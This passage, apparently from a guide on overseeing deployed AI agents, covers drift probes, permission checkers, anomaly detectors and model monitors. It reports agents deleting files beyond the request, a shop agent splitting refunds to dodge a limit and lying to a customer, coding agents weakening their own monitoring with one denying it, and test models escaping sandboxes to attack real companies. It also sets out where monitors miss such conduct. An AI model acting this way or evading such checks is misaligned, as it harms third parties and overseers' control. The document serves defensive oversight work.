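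Harmless look-ups should go to live services. A copy of the courier's tracking service, for example, would not show that the courier had started marking parcels as late sooner than before. The shop can run each complaint twice, once with the agent's memory from launch and once with a copy of its current memory. If only the second result changes, the notes stored in memory are probably responsible.

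The best probes for drift are often cases with several acceptable answers. Suppose the agent normally refunds a cracked kettle in 60% of runs and otherwise offers a replacement or a voucher. If the shop runs this case 50 times a night, it expects 30 refunds. If it sets the alarm to go off at 40 or more refunds, an unchanged agent triggers it about once in 450 nights. If somebody shortens the prompt and the refund rate jumps to 90%, the alarm has a 99% chance of going off on the first night. A token probe sent to the model without the agent's prompt would miss this change, and a test that only checked whether the agent followed the policy would pass every run.

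Small changes in success rates take far more runs to detect than large ones. The company Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day through the latest release of Claude Code. It has no affiliation with the companies that develop the leading models, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant with one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400. A tracker of this size would almost certainly have missed a drop like the 3% one caused by Claude Code's length limits, which lasted only four days.

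Bjarnason and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. With 500 tasks, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine full runs, or 4,500 attempts, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts.

Choosing tasks carefully can reduce these numbers. Suppose a fault halves the agent's odds of success on every task. On a task with a 50% success rate, the rate falls to 33%, and by the usual formula about 130 runs before the fault and 130 after it are enough to detect the drop. On a task with a 99% success rate, the rate falls only to 98%, and detection takes about 2,400 runs before and 2,400 after. Unreliable tasks, like the 16 in *AgentLens*, are therefore worth keeping for this purpose, even though they make poor regression tests. Marginlab also records the number of tool calls, running time and cost, which may change before the success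 rate does.

Running both kinds of probe helps the shop find the source of a change. If the nightly refunds shift while the token probes stay steady, the cause is more likely to be the prompt, a tool or the memory than the model. If the token probes shift as well, the shop should ask its provider whether the model has changed.

### Changed fingerprints and changed conduct

A changed fingerprint doesn't show that an agent behaves worse, or even differently in any way that matters. Parasail's replacement hardware altered the fingerprint of a model whose weights may well have been the same. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on programming tasks, and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.392). Some pairs produced very different text but had similar scores, often because both failed nearly every task in different ways.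 The most sensitive methods make this problem worse, because they can detect a single step of training on ordinary conversations. An operator can use a probe to trigger a fuller evaluation, but shouldn't roll back an agent because of the probe alone.

An unchanged fingerprint does not prove safe conduct either. A probe that reads only the first token can miss a change that makes answers shorter. A provider that caches answers to repeated requests could return an old answer and accidentally hide a new model. Rare faults are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a day of hourly probes would have had only an 18% chance of including a misrouted request.

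Above all, a stable fingerprint shows only that the agent still resembles its baseline, including the baseline's faults. If the agent has always split large refunds, the nightly kettle complaint would never reveal it, because a $60 refund is below the limit and the agent has no reason to split it. Adding a $160 order to the schedule would help, but if the agent splits such a refund once in 1,000 attempts, 50 attempts a night would produce one case in about three weeks on average. A customer may well receive two $80 payments before then, and the shop can find them only by examining that customer's run.

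## Flagging actions nobody authorised

The run in which the agent pays a customer $80 twice on a $160 order is unusual, and it also breaks the shop's policy. An anomaly detector, which learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them, can establish only that the run is unusual. An action can easily be unusual without being unauthorised, or the reverse.

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
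|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Refunding $60 for a cracked kettle after looking up the order | Making the same $60 refund the day after the shop suspended automatic refunds |
| **Unusual** | Refunding 40 customers in an hour because staff ordered a product recall | Paying $80 twice on a $160 order |

A perfect anomaly detector would flag both actions in the bottom row and neither in the top row. It would alert staff to refunds they had ordered themselves, and it would miss the refund made during the suspension, because that refund looks like thousands of legitimate ones. An alert is therefore a reason to read a trace, but the reader still has to compare the action with the rules.

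*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns AI agents that employees install without their company's approval, concludes that authorisation is a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour. It demonstrates this with a "behavioural twin", in which an agent and an ordinary program run the same script with the same pattern of network connections and differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that ignores the identity of that service has to flag both or neither.

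### Comparing each call with the rules

The direct way to find a breach is to check each tool call against the recorded permissions, limits and approvals. Suppose the agent tries to refund $160 in one payment. Before the refund tool runs, a small program outside the model reads the call and asks:

- May this agent use the refund tool, and are automatic refunds switched on?
- Does the order belong to the customer in this conversation?
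- How much has the shop already refunded on this order, and would the new total exceed $100?
- If so, has a member of staff approved this amount for this order?

The program blocks the call because the total would exceed $100 and nobody has approved it. This check needs no training data or statistics, and the program can report which rule the agent broke. It also stops the second $80 payment because it adds up earlier refunds. It can still be wrong if its records are wrong, for example if a withdrawn approval remains in the database.

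Simple rules can work well at scale. Uber uses a rule to search employees' prompts to coding agents for text that looks like a password or access key. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 206 of the 212 credentials the rule flagged across hundreds of thousands of sessions were real, a precision of 97.2%. The paper also reports that such rules fail when detection depends on what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

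Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent opens the customer's full payment history. The agent is allowed to use the payment history tool, and the history belongs to the right customer, so the call passes every check. But nobody asked for the history, and the agent doesn't need it to answer the question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls this "data overreach" and gives the example of an agent that reads a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. "Action overreach" means taking an action the task didn't call for, such as phoning the airport.

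Overreach can be destructive. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asks Claude Code to clean up a directory of five files. The agent deletes all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Each deletion used a permitted command in the right directory. The paper defines an action *op* as overeager if

op ∉ A, and op changes something or reads something sensitive,

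where A is the set of actions that the request authorises, "explicitly or implicitly". Software can test the second condition by comparing the files before and after and logging what the agent read. The difficulty is in A, because somebody has to decide what a casual request implies.

Narrower permissions reduce this problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that permissions specify whose resources they cover, since access to a shared calendar doesn't authorise an agent to cancel a colleague's meeting. The shop could likewise give the agent access to the payment history only in conversations about a disputed payment.

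### Asking a model whether an action is in scope

Some products use a language model to decide whether an action is authorised when no rule settles it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such checker. Read-only tools and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check. Riskier calls go to a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it reviews the call again and reasons before deciding. It is instructed to treat everything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

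Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

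Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that permission checkers often fail because they haven't been given the rule the agent is breaking. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The benchmark defines which objects the agent may change, but its requests deliberately omit some of those limits. The three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result, so even a capable checker could not have known it.

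The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only Alex's files, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

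Both kinds of error fell, which is striking because detectors usually reduce one at the expense of the other. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the checker did not bring a similar improvement. Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from 10 of 24 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

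These results probably overstate what an operator can achieve. Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. A shop writing its own rules will miss some cases, such as gifts. The results still suggest spending the first week of work on the rules rather than on a better checker.

It is less clear whether a checker should see tool results. Anthropic hides them because an attacker can plant instructions in them, and because its checker did worse on overeager actions when it could see the results and the agent's messages. Yang and colleagues found that, once the rules were explicit, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% across nine models given the same test. Misses on job cancellations fell from 60% to 4%, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. A sensible compromise is to give the checker a few facts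 from a trusted database, such as an order's owner and value. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it now also gives its classifier information on whether the destination of a code upload is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

The checker also has to act on what it finds. In one run with explicit rules, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It still approved 16 of them, nearly always citing their small scale or how easily they could be reversed. An operator who wants limits to hold has to make the checker block any action that lacks authority, whatever its risk.

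A person's recorded approval is weaker evidence of authorisation than it looks. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the shop's staff approve refunds at a similar rate, they approved some of the refunds in its database without considering them.

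### Three detectors that learn normal behaviour

Rules and permission checkers can miss a kind of misconduct that nobody foresaw. Anomaly detectors try to cover that gap by learning from past runs. Researchers usually report their results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that really are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous runs that the detector flags):

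F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

**TraceAegis**, by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), learns the normal order of tool calls and the circumstances in which they occur. It reads the log of a gateway, a server that all the calls pass through. The log contains each tool's inputs and outputs but not the agent's prompt or reasoning, so the method also works with a model rented from another company.

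In training, the software gives each tool a level based on how early it occurs in normal runs. For the refund agent, the order look-up tool would be on level 1, the policy tool on level 2, and the refund, replacement and voucher tools on level 3. The software then splits each run into short paths through the levels, such as look-up → policy → refund. A language model writes down the conditions under which each path occurred and merges similar cases into a rule, for example that cracked or dented goods lead to a refund.

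TraceAegis checks each new run in two steps. It flags the run if any of its paths never occurred in training. Otherwise, a language model compares the run's details with the rule and flags the run if they don't fit. TraceAegis produces no numerical score, so an operator who gets too many alarms has no threshold to raise.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinics and one that submits purchase requests. With the two best language models, F1 was between 0.93 and 0.97. With the weakest, it was 0.81 for the clinic agent and 0.74 for the purchasing agent.

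**TrajAD**, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also tries to locate the faulty step. The researchers took good traces from tasks such as maths, programming and web browsing, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue the run from the error. They knew which step they had altered, so they didn't have to label the traces by hand. Pairing the 31,742 altered traces with their originals gave a dataset of 63,484 traces.

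They used 90% of this data to train a small language model with 4 billion parameters. The model takes the task and the trace as input, including the agent's reasoning, and outputs "normal" or "anomaly" and the number of the first faulty step. Like TraceAegis, it has no adjustable threshold. Its F1, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, was 81.8%. It located and described the error correctly in 53.8% of cases, compared with less than 10% for general models of similar size. When the researchers left one kind of task out of training, detection on that task was still good (83.1%), but the rate of correct location fell to 38.3%.

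Identifying the faulty step lets an agent retry from there instead of restarting the whole task. This works better for programming than for issuing refunds, because going back a step doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

**Trajectory Guard**, by Advani (2026), tests whether a run fits its task and whether its steps form a sensible sequence. It converts the task description into a vector of 128 numbers. A small neural network reads the steps in order and compresses them into another vector of the same length, from which it tries to reconstruct the original sequence. Training on 5,752 good traces minimises

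L = L_task + 0.5 × L_order

L_task is large when a task's vector is not clearly closer to its own trace than to other tasks' traces, and L_order is large when the network reconstructs the steps badly. A run therefore looks anomalous if it belongs to a different task or if its steps don't follow a familiar pattern. Using both terms gave an F1 of 0.92 in validation, against 0.82 for the task term alone and 0.75 for the order term alone.

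Advani set the alarm threshold at the value that gave the highest F1 on a validation set in which half the runs were anomalous. On the roughly balanced test sets, F1 was 0.88 and 0.94. A check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, which is fast enough to check every call before it runs. The language models used for comparison took 557 to 892 milliseconds. F1 falls from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, because the network has to compress every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

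The test data say little about how well any of the three would detect breaches.

| Detector | Anomalous runs in the tests | Breaches or mere errors? | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | 300 per simulated agent, all staged | Some breaches, such as searching for sensitive files; some errors, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry | 3–8% with the two best models |
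| TrajAD | Altered copies of good traces, all synthetic | Errors, loops and needless steps | Not stated |
| Trajectory Guard | 836 written by GPT-5, 3,802 from a security benchmark, 184 from logs of failed runs | Out-of-place or malformed steps in the GPT-5 set, attacks in the benchmark, errors in the logs | 4–10% on the GPT-5 sets, unknown for the others |

The percentages in the last column follow from the published precision and recall. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of the runs from the security benchmark and 92% of those from the failure logs. Neither source contains normal runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100% on both.

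TrajAD's training data contain no category for agents exceeding their authority. TrajAD might flag the refund agent for looking up the same order three times, which is harmless. But if the agent splits a refund without errors or wasted steps, TrajAD could well classify that as normal.

### Why most alerts would be false

An F1 of 0.94 on balanced data can go with an almost useless stream of alerts, because unauthorised actions are rare in practice. Let π be the share of actions that are unauthorised, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The share of alerts that are correct is

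precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is unauthorised, and a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. A million actions include 100 unauthorised ones, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 authorised actions, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of the authorised actions, a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

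If the shop's agent makes about five tool calls per run, it makes 50,000 a month, of which five would be unauthorised.

| False positive rate | False alarms per month | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,000 | 1 in 445 |
| 1% | 500 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.009% | 4.5 | 1 in 2 |

With a 1% false positive rate and five minutes per alert, the shop's staff spend 42 hours a month checking alerts to find four or five bad actions. Scoring whole runs instead of single actions helps somewhat. If the five bad actions fall in five of the month's 10,000 runs, a detector that wrongly flags 4% of normal runs gives about 400 false alarms, and roughly one alert in 90 is correct.

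Small tests also can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator would need to test about 33,000 acceptable actions without a false alarm to be confident that the rate is below 0.009%. The published scores for TraceAegis imply that each of its tests used only 300 normal runs.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for systems that detect computer intrusions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of trace detectors, including those of TraceAegis, TrajAD and Trajectory Guard. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

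Abbasi and colleagues then built several detectors of their own. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts were correct when attacks made up 2% of runs, and only 0.4% when they made up 0.1%. The 7.6% figure rose to 11.7% when the harmless runs in the test were all ordinary and fell to 3.9% when they were all difficult. A detector from another group did worse, flagging 66.7% of benign traces according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026).

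### Making the alerts manageable

Staff can start with alerts about the actions that could do the most harm. Suppose payments make up 5,000 of the shop's 50,000 monthly actions and four of the five unauthorised ones. At 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, staff who read only the payment alerts will see about 54 alerts instead of 504, and one in 15 will be correct instead of one in 112. But an agent could read customers' payment histories for months while the alerts about it go unread at the bottom of the list.

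Grouping related alerts also saves work. If the courier renames a field and that makes 40 runs look odd, the shop can investigate once instead of 40 times. Grouping by order would turn two alerts about ordinary $80 refunds into one about a $160 refund, which is much easier to judge.

Combining weak signals about the same person or account can make detection more accurate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on security logs. Comparing each account with its normal behaviour detected 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to ten a day, it detected 7%. Adding up the same kinds of signal for each identity, with more weight on rare ones, cut false alarms to 30 a day, and detected 49% of attacks under the ten-a-day limit. The best version detected 67–71%. These were attacks on computer systems, not misconduct by AI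 agents, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

The shop can also run a slower, more careful check on whatever the first detector flags. If this check keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, the 504 alerts shrink to about 14, of which four are real. Overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. These figures depend on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both use similar models and wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate refund.

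Anthropic's permission checker shows the same trade-off on real data. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut wrong flags to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 1 call in 10,000 were unauthorised, only about one block in 50 would be correct even after both stages. Anthropic can tolerate this because a wrong block usually causes little disruption. The agent looks for another way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An alert that calls in a person every time needs a much lower false positive rate.

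### New tasks, bad baselines and harm in small steps

TraceAegis flags legitimate new tasks as anomalies. If the shop starts selling furniture and gives the agent a tool for arranging collections, TraceAegis will flag every run that uses the tool, because that path never occurred in training.

Abbasi and colleagues simulated unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from detectors. One detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when every tool name was visible and 73.7% when all were hidden. Hiding some names during training as well kept the rate between about 5% and 7%, although the detector still became worse at telling attacks from harmless runs. An operator can also tell the detector when a new tool goes live, have people review the first few hundred runs that use it, and add the acceptable ones to the training data.

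Moving a detector to a different agent is riskier. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, and none did better than chance. One of these designs had an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the second benchmark alone. It had apparently learned to recognise the wording of that benchmark's attacks, since five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no benign run. A released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.93. When the monitor uses an open model, though, fewer than 10% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of runs were hijacked. The researchers didn't test TraceAegis, TrajAD or Trajectory Guard, which may transfer better, but it isn't safe to assume that they do.

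A detector can also learn to treat bad conduct as normal, such as any split refunds from the agent's trial period. TraceAegis is especially vulnerable because it never removes a learned relation between tools, so one bad run in the training data can permanently stop it from flagging the same path. Before training, the shop should run its explicit rules over the data and remove the runs that break them. This catches only misconduct that the shop already has a rule for, so people should also read a sample of the remaining runs.

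The hardest cases are harmful sequences in which every step is normal. TraceAegis would probably fail to flag the double payment even if its training data were clean. Its published algorithm separates tools on the same level, so it would split the run into two identical paths, each look-up → policy → refund. Both paths are familiar, each payment is within the limit, and the goods are damaged. Splitting the run makes the method flexible about order, but it also discards the fact that the refund happened twice.

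Harm can also build up across runs that a detector examines separately. An agent that opens one customer's address in each of 500 runs may be doing its job or compiling a list. To catch list-building, the shop has to count actions per customer, per agent and per day. In the security-log experiments, counting by account, data table and hour of the day caught 29 of 39 data thefts with no extra false alarms. Leaving out the hour caused alarms about nightly backups.

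### Learned detectors or explicit rules

The case for learned detectors is that nobody can list every way an agent might misbehave. In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught an attack in which an agent wrote its report before checking its findings. The attack contained no suspicious text, and few people would think to write a rule about the order of those two steps. Learned detectors also adapt to each agent, whereas rules have to be written and maintained by people, who write bad ones under pressure. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had created permission rules so broad that the agent could run almost any command.

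Explicit rules have better evidence behind them than detectors do for deciding whether an action was authorised. A rule that states the policy correctly can establish a breach, gives staff a reason they can check, and doesn't become less accurate when breaches are rare. The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that writing the rules down also improves the agent's conduct, which no detector does.

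*Agent-Sentry* (Psounis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It first compares a run with learned patterns, then applies fixed checks, and sends only the cases that remain unclear to a language model. It also records the source of every tool argument's value. For the refund agent, this could reveal that an account number came from text in a customer's photograph instead of the order record, even though the refund call itself looks normal.

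A shop with 10,000 runs a month is better off using rules to block actions and a learned detector only to choose which traces people review. The detector's false alarms then waste some of the reviewers' time but don't stop a customer's refund. When a reviewer finds a real breach, the shop can write a rule against it.

### Results from deployed agents

TraceAegis is the only one of the three anomaly detectors with a published test inside a company. The researchers attacked a system that searches code for security flaws, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. They ran these attacks in a sandbox and didn't report how often TraceAegis flagged the system's ordinary work. None of the three detectors has a published false positive rate on live traffic.

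The most informative field results come from Uber's ADR, which examines more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. It uses language models to look for threats, so it isn't an anomaly detector in the same sense. A quick check filters out clearly harmless sessions, and a more capable model with access to the tools' source code, company policies and a list of known attacks investigates the rest.

Li and colleagues report that ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks in Uber's own benchmark and raised no false alarms on its 260 harmless tasks. In production, analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as true, 17% as true but not malicious (mostly staff testing the company's security) and 49% as false. These results are compatible because, even with no false alarms in 260 tasks, the underlying false-alarm rate could still be 1.2%, which would mean about 120 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. Many of the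 false alarms in production came from long, complicated sessions, such as the analysis of large programs.

Even so, a third of alerts were true, which is far more than one might expect from the base-rate calculation. This may be mainly because the most common true alerts concerned exposed passwords and keys, which were not especially rare. Uber detected hundreds of them, while other kinds of attack were extremely rare. The figure is therefore little evidence of how well ADR would find something like a split refund.

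In May and June 2026, Anthropic also had a model review real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, grading how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each group.

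Uber's figures don't include the share of real breaches that ADR misses in production, and alerts alone can't reveal it. To estimate it, people must read a random sample of the runs the detector passed. This takes a lot of reading when breaches are rare. If the shop's staff read 300 unflagged runs and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of unflagged runs could still contain a breach, or about 100 a month.

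## Using models to read traces for misconduct

Rules and anomaly detectors won't find every breach, and the shop can't pay people to read 10,000 traces a month. A language model can read them all, and one that reads traces to find unauthorised or deceptive conduct is called a model monitor. Its verdicts need the same correction for errors as a model judge's, but it looks for different things. A judge might pass a run because the customer got the right refund, while a monitor would flag it because the agent lied along the way.

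### From the trace to a reviewer

Suppose a customer asks to return a kettle a week after the deadline. The agent refuses, as the policy requires, but falsely says that a manager has reviewed the case. The agent made no forbidden tool calls, and the order of its calls was normal, so a check on either would not catch the false claim.

The monitor receives the trace, the refund policy, the record of approvals and a written list of conduct to look for. It compares the agent's message with the approvals, finds no hand-off to staff, and reports that the agent made a false statement to a customer. It also assigns a severity level. The shop might rate needless look-ups as low, false statements and split refunds as moderate, and any attempt by the agent to change its own limits or logs as high. Low-severity cases can wait for a weekly review, staff read moderate ones the same day, and high-severity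 ones trigger an immediate page. The shop should store each reviewer's verdict to measure how many alerts were correct.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes monitors that review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning (chain of thought), or both. Some operators add another check to remove false alarms before a case reaches people. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors combines Claude Opus 4.8, working from written instructions, with a second filter.

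### Reviewing a run afterwards or blocking an action first

The shop can run its monitor when the agent has finished, or before each tool call takes effect.

| | Review after the run | Blocking before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for the customer | None | A few seconds per check |
| What the monitor reads | The whole trace, once | The trace so far, again at every check |
| Cost of a false alarm | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | A legitimate refund stops |
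| Harm prevented | Repeats of the same conduct | The action itself |

Blocking requires more reading than reviewing a finished run because the monitor rereads the trace at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the trace, reviewing a finished five-step run takes 5,000 tokens, while checking every step takes 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000. For a run of n steps, checking every step takes (n + 1)/2 times as much reading, or about 100 times as much for a coding agent that takes 200 steps. At two seconds per check, the checks also add almost seven minutes to that run. Engineers can reduce both the reading and the delay by storing the results of earlier reading or checking only risky calls.

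False alarms also do more harm. If the shop checks only its 5,000 monthly payments and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, 50 customers a month have a legitimate refund stopped.

Blocking can prevent irreversible harm, such as a payment to a customer who then closes the account. This advantage is smaller in long runs, because a monitor that lags behind the agent can still stop it before it finishes. In one of Anthropic's test incidents, a model reached the real internet at about action 30 and published a malicious software package at about action 1,400 of some 1,880. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spread, a reviewer had at least seven hours to step in. OpenAI sends the more serious alerts about its internal coding agents to people within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks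 before those agents act.

For the shop, blocking makes sense for payments and review after the run for everything else.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

The largest published set of results comes from OpenAI, which in March 2026 described a monitor that reads the work of the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which safety and security staff reviewed. Many of these alerts occurred because employees were deliberately trying to provoke misconduct. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

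A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can manage. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and found others that might have gone unnoticed.

A monitor that flags every case employees report can still have a recall well below 100%, because recall also depends on the misconduct that no employee noticed. Suppose 1,000 runs contain misconduct, and 50 of them are so conspicuous that employees report them. If the monitor flags all 50, plus 380 of the other 950, its recall is 430/1,000 = 43%.

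Ecologists have a formula for estimating a total from two incomplete counts. If employees find *a* cases, the monitor finds *b*, and *c* cases appear on both lists, then

estimated total = a × b / c

In the example, this gives 50 × 430/50 = 430, so the monitor appears to have missed nothing, when it missed 570 cases. The formula works only if the two searches are independent, and these aren't, because people and monitors both tend to notice blatant cases. The number of reports also matters, because a monitor that flagged all of 20 reported cases could still miss up to 14% of equally conspicuous ones.

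The absence of top-severity alerts needs the same caution. By the 3/n rule, no alerts in 10 million runs means that such alerts occur in fewer than about 3 runs per 10 million. Scheming could be more common than that, because the monitor may miss some cases. If it recognises only one case in ten, there could have been up to 30 cases in those runs. The deliberate tests are more useful for measuring recall, because the testers know which runs contain misconduct, but the tests cover only the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of.

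In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two further cases from internal use, which SecurityWeek summarises as agents reading routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that one agent denied having done so and that the reason for the behaviour is still unknown. The agents' actions were unauthorised in both cases, because a request for routine coding gives an agent no authority over the system that monitors it.

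The cases show that even a more capable monitor would detect nothing if a person or program switched it off. An operator should keep the monitor and its logs under an account that the agent can't change, and treat missing logs as enough to raise an alarm.

### Anthropic's searches of past traces

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one run in 23,500.

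In all six, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. Four of the six runs hit this company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package mentioned above, which ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
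- An internal research model compromised another company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look, but the earliest had happened in April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

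The search also missed a batch of traces. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. They included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million traces from training, testing and other work. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million traces (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

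The cheap scan made the search affordable. At the price Li paid for each short judge call, reviewing the 9.2 million traces the scan passed on would cost around $14,000, compared with $750,000 for all 481 million. But it would have excluded any incident without a recognisable sign of internet access, so Claude could not have reviewed those incidents.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. Even if they were randomly sampled, the search could still miss up to 53% of such incidents (95% confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/4)).

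### How the monitors performed on these incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had announced in July. None of these monitors had been running during the evaluations.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which block hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
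| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 66% | Denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads traces afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% | Flagged the incident after the model had described the harm |

Anthropic says that its new live blocking monitors also catch these behaviours reliably. It built them specifically to detect agents leaving their test environments, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would handle other kinds of misconduct.

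The cyber classifiers' perfect results in the table don't show that they can tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. They flagged many steps before the models had reached the internet, when the models were still attacking their assigned fictional targets. The classifiers would have protected the real companies by stopping the whole exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

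A denial rate of 7% is too low to rely on for blocking, because 93% of the harmful actions go ahead. It may still be enough for an alarm. If each of 50 harmful actions had an independent 7% chance of being denied, the chance of at least one denial would be 1 − 0.93⁵⁰ = 97%. A person who investigated the first denial could then stop the run, if denials of harmless actions were rare enough to investigate them all.

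The opposite happened with the monitor that reads traces afterwards. If it flagged 1% of the roughly 1,880 actions in the Mythos 5 run, it raised about 19 flags, yet Anthropic counts this incident as a probable miss. In a run that long, 19 scattered flags may be hard to tell apart from ordinary false alarms. An operator therefore has to decide in advance how many flags in one run should prompt a review.

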